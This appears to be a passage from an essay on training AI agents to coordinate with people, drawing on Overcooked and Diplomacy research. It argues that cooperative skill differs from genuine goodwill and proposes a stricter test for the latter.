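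A simple case is two people who meet in a corridor. Both pass if each keeps left or if each keeps right, so neither rule is better. Copies of one agent always share a rule. If a task involves three such arbitrary choices and two agents settled them separately at random, they agree on all three with a probability of only

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 12.5\%$$

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) showed the effect with people in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with human partners. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, these agents used only one of the two pots, although people used both. The researchers then recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and trained a new agent with that model as its partner. On the whole,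 this agent worked better with real people than the self-play agents did, because it had learned to adapt to its partner.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. In Diplomacy, players control European powers and need allies, although only one player can win outright. In the "no-press" version, they cannot send messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves. An agent trained without human data played better than people in a two-player variant. In the full seven-player game, it had learned a way of playing that did not fit with that of agents whose training had started from human games. The seven-player evidence comes from games between programs, but it suggests that a group of self-trained agents can settle on customs that outsiders do not share.

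Later work found ways to reduce this problem. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained several Overcooked agents separately so that they developed different habits. They also kept copies of each agent from earlier in training, when it was less skilled. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all of them. When paired with people, it scored higher than agents trained through ordinary self-play or with a model of human players. People also strongly preferred it as a partner. This supports Cannell's case for variety, since the agent worked well with people despite being trained without human data.

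A small amount of human behaviour in training can also help. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained agents to seek reward while staying close to the way people play. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of the agent had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. The self-play cars also improved with half an hour of recorded human driving.

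These successes concern skill, which is easier to transfer than goodwill, and an agent could achieve them without caring about people. In Overcooked, the agent and the person receive the same reward for every soup, so the agent never has to choose between its own interests and its partner's. In Diplomacy, the agent works for its own score, and playing well with people includes knowing when to abandon an ally.

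A stricter test might now be possible in Softmax's "coworlds", online multiplayer games where people and their coding agents compete and cooperate in public leagues. Softmax says that the skills agents gain there, including cooperation and negotiation, carry over into the real world, but it offers no measurements with that claim. League rankings would not show whether agents have goodwill toward people either, because an agent can climb them by cooperating only when it benefits. A test of goodwill would have to include games in which helping a person means giving up something the agent wants, and nobody can return the favor or punish the agent later.
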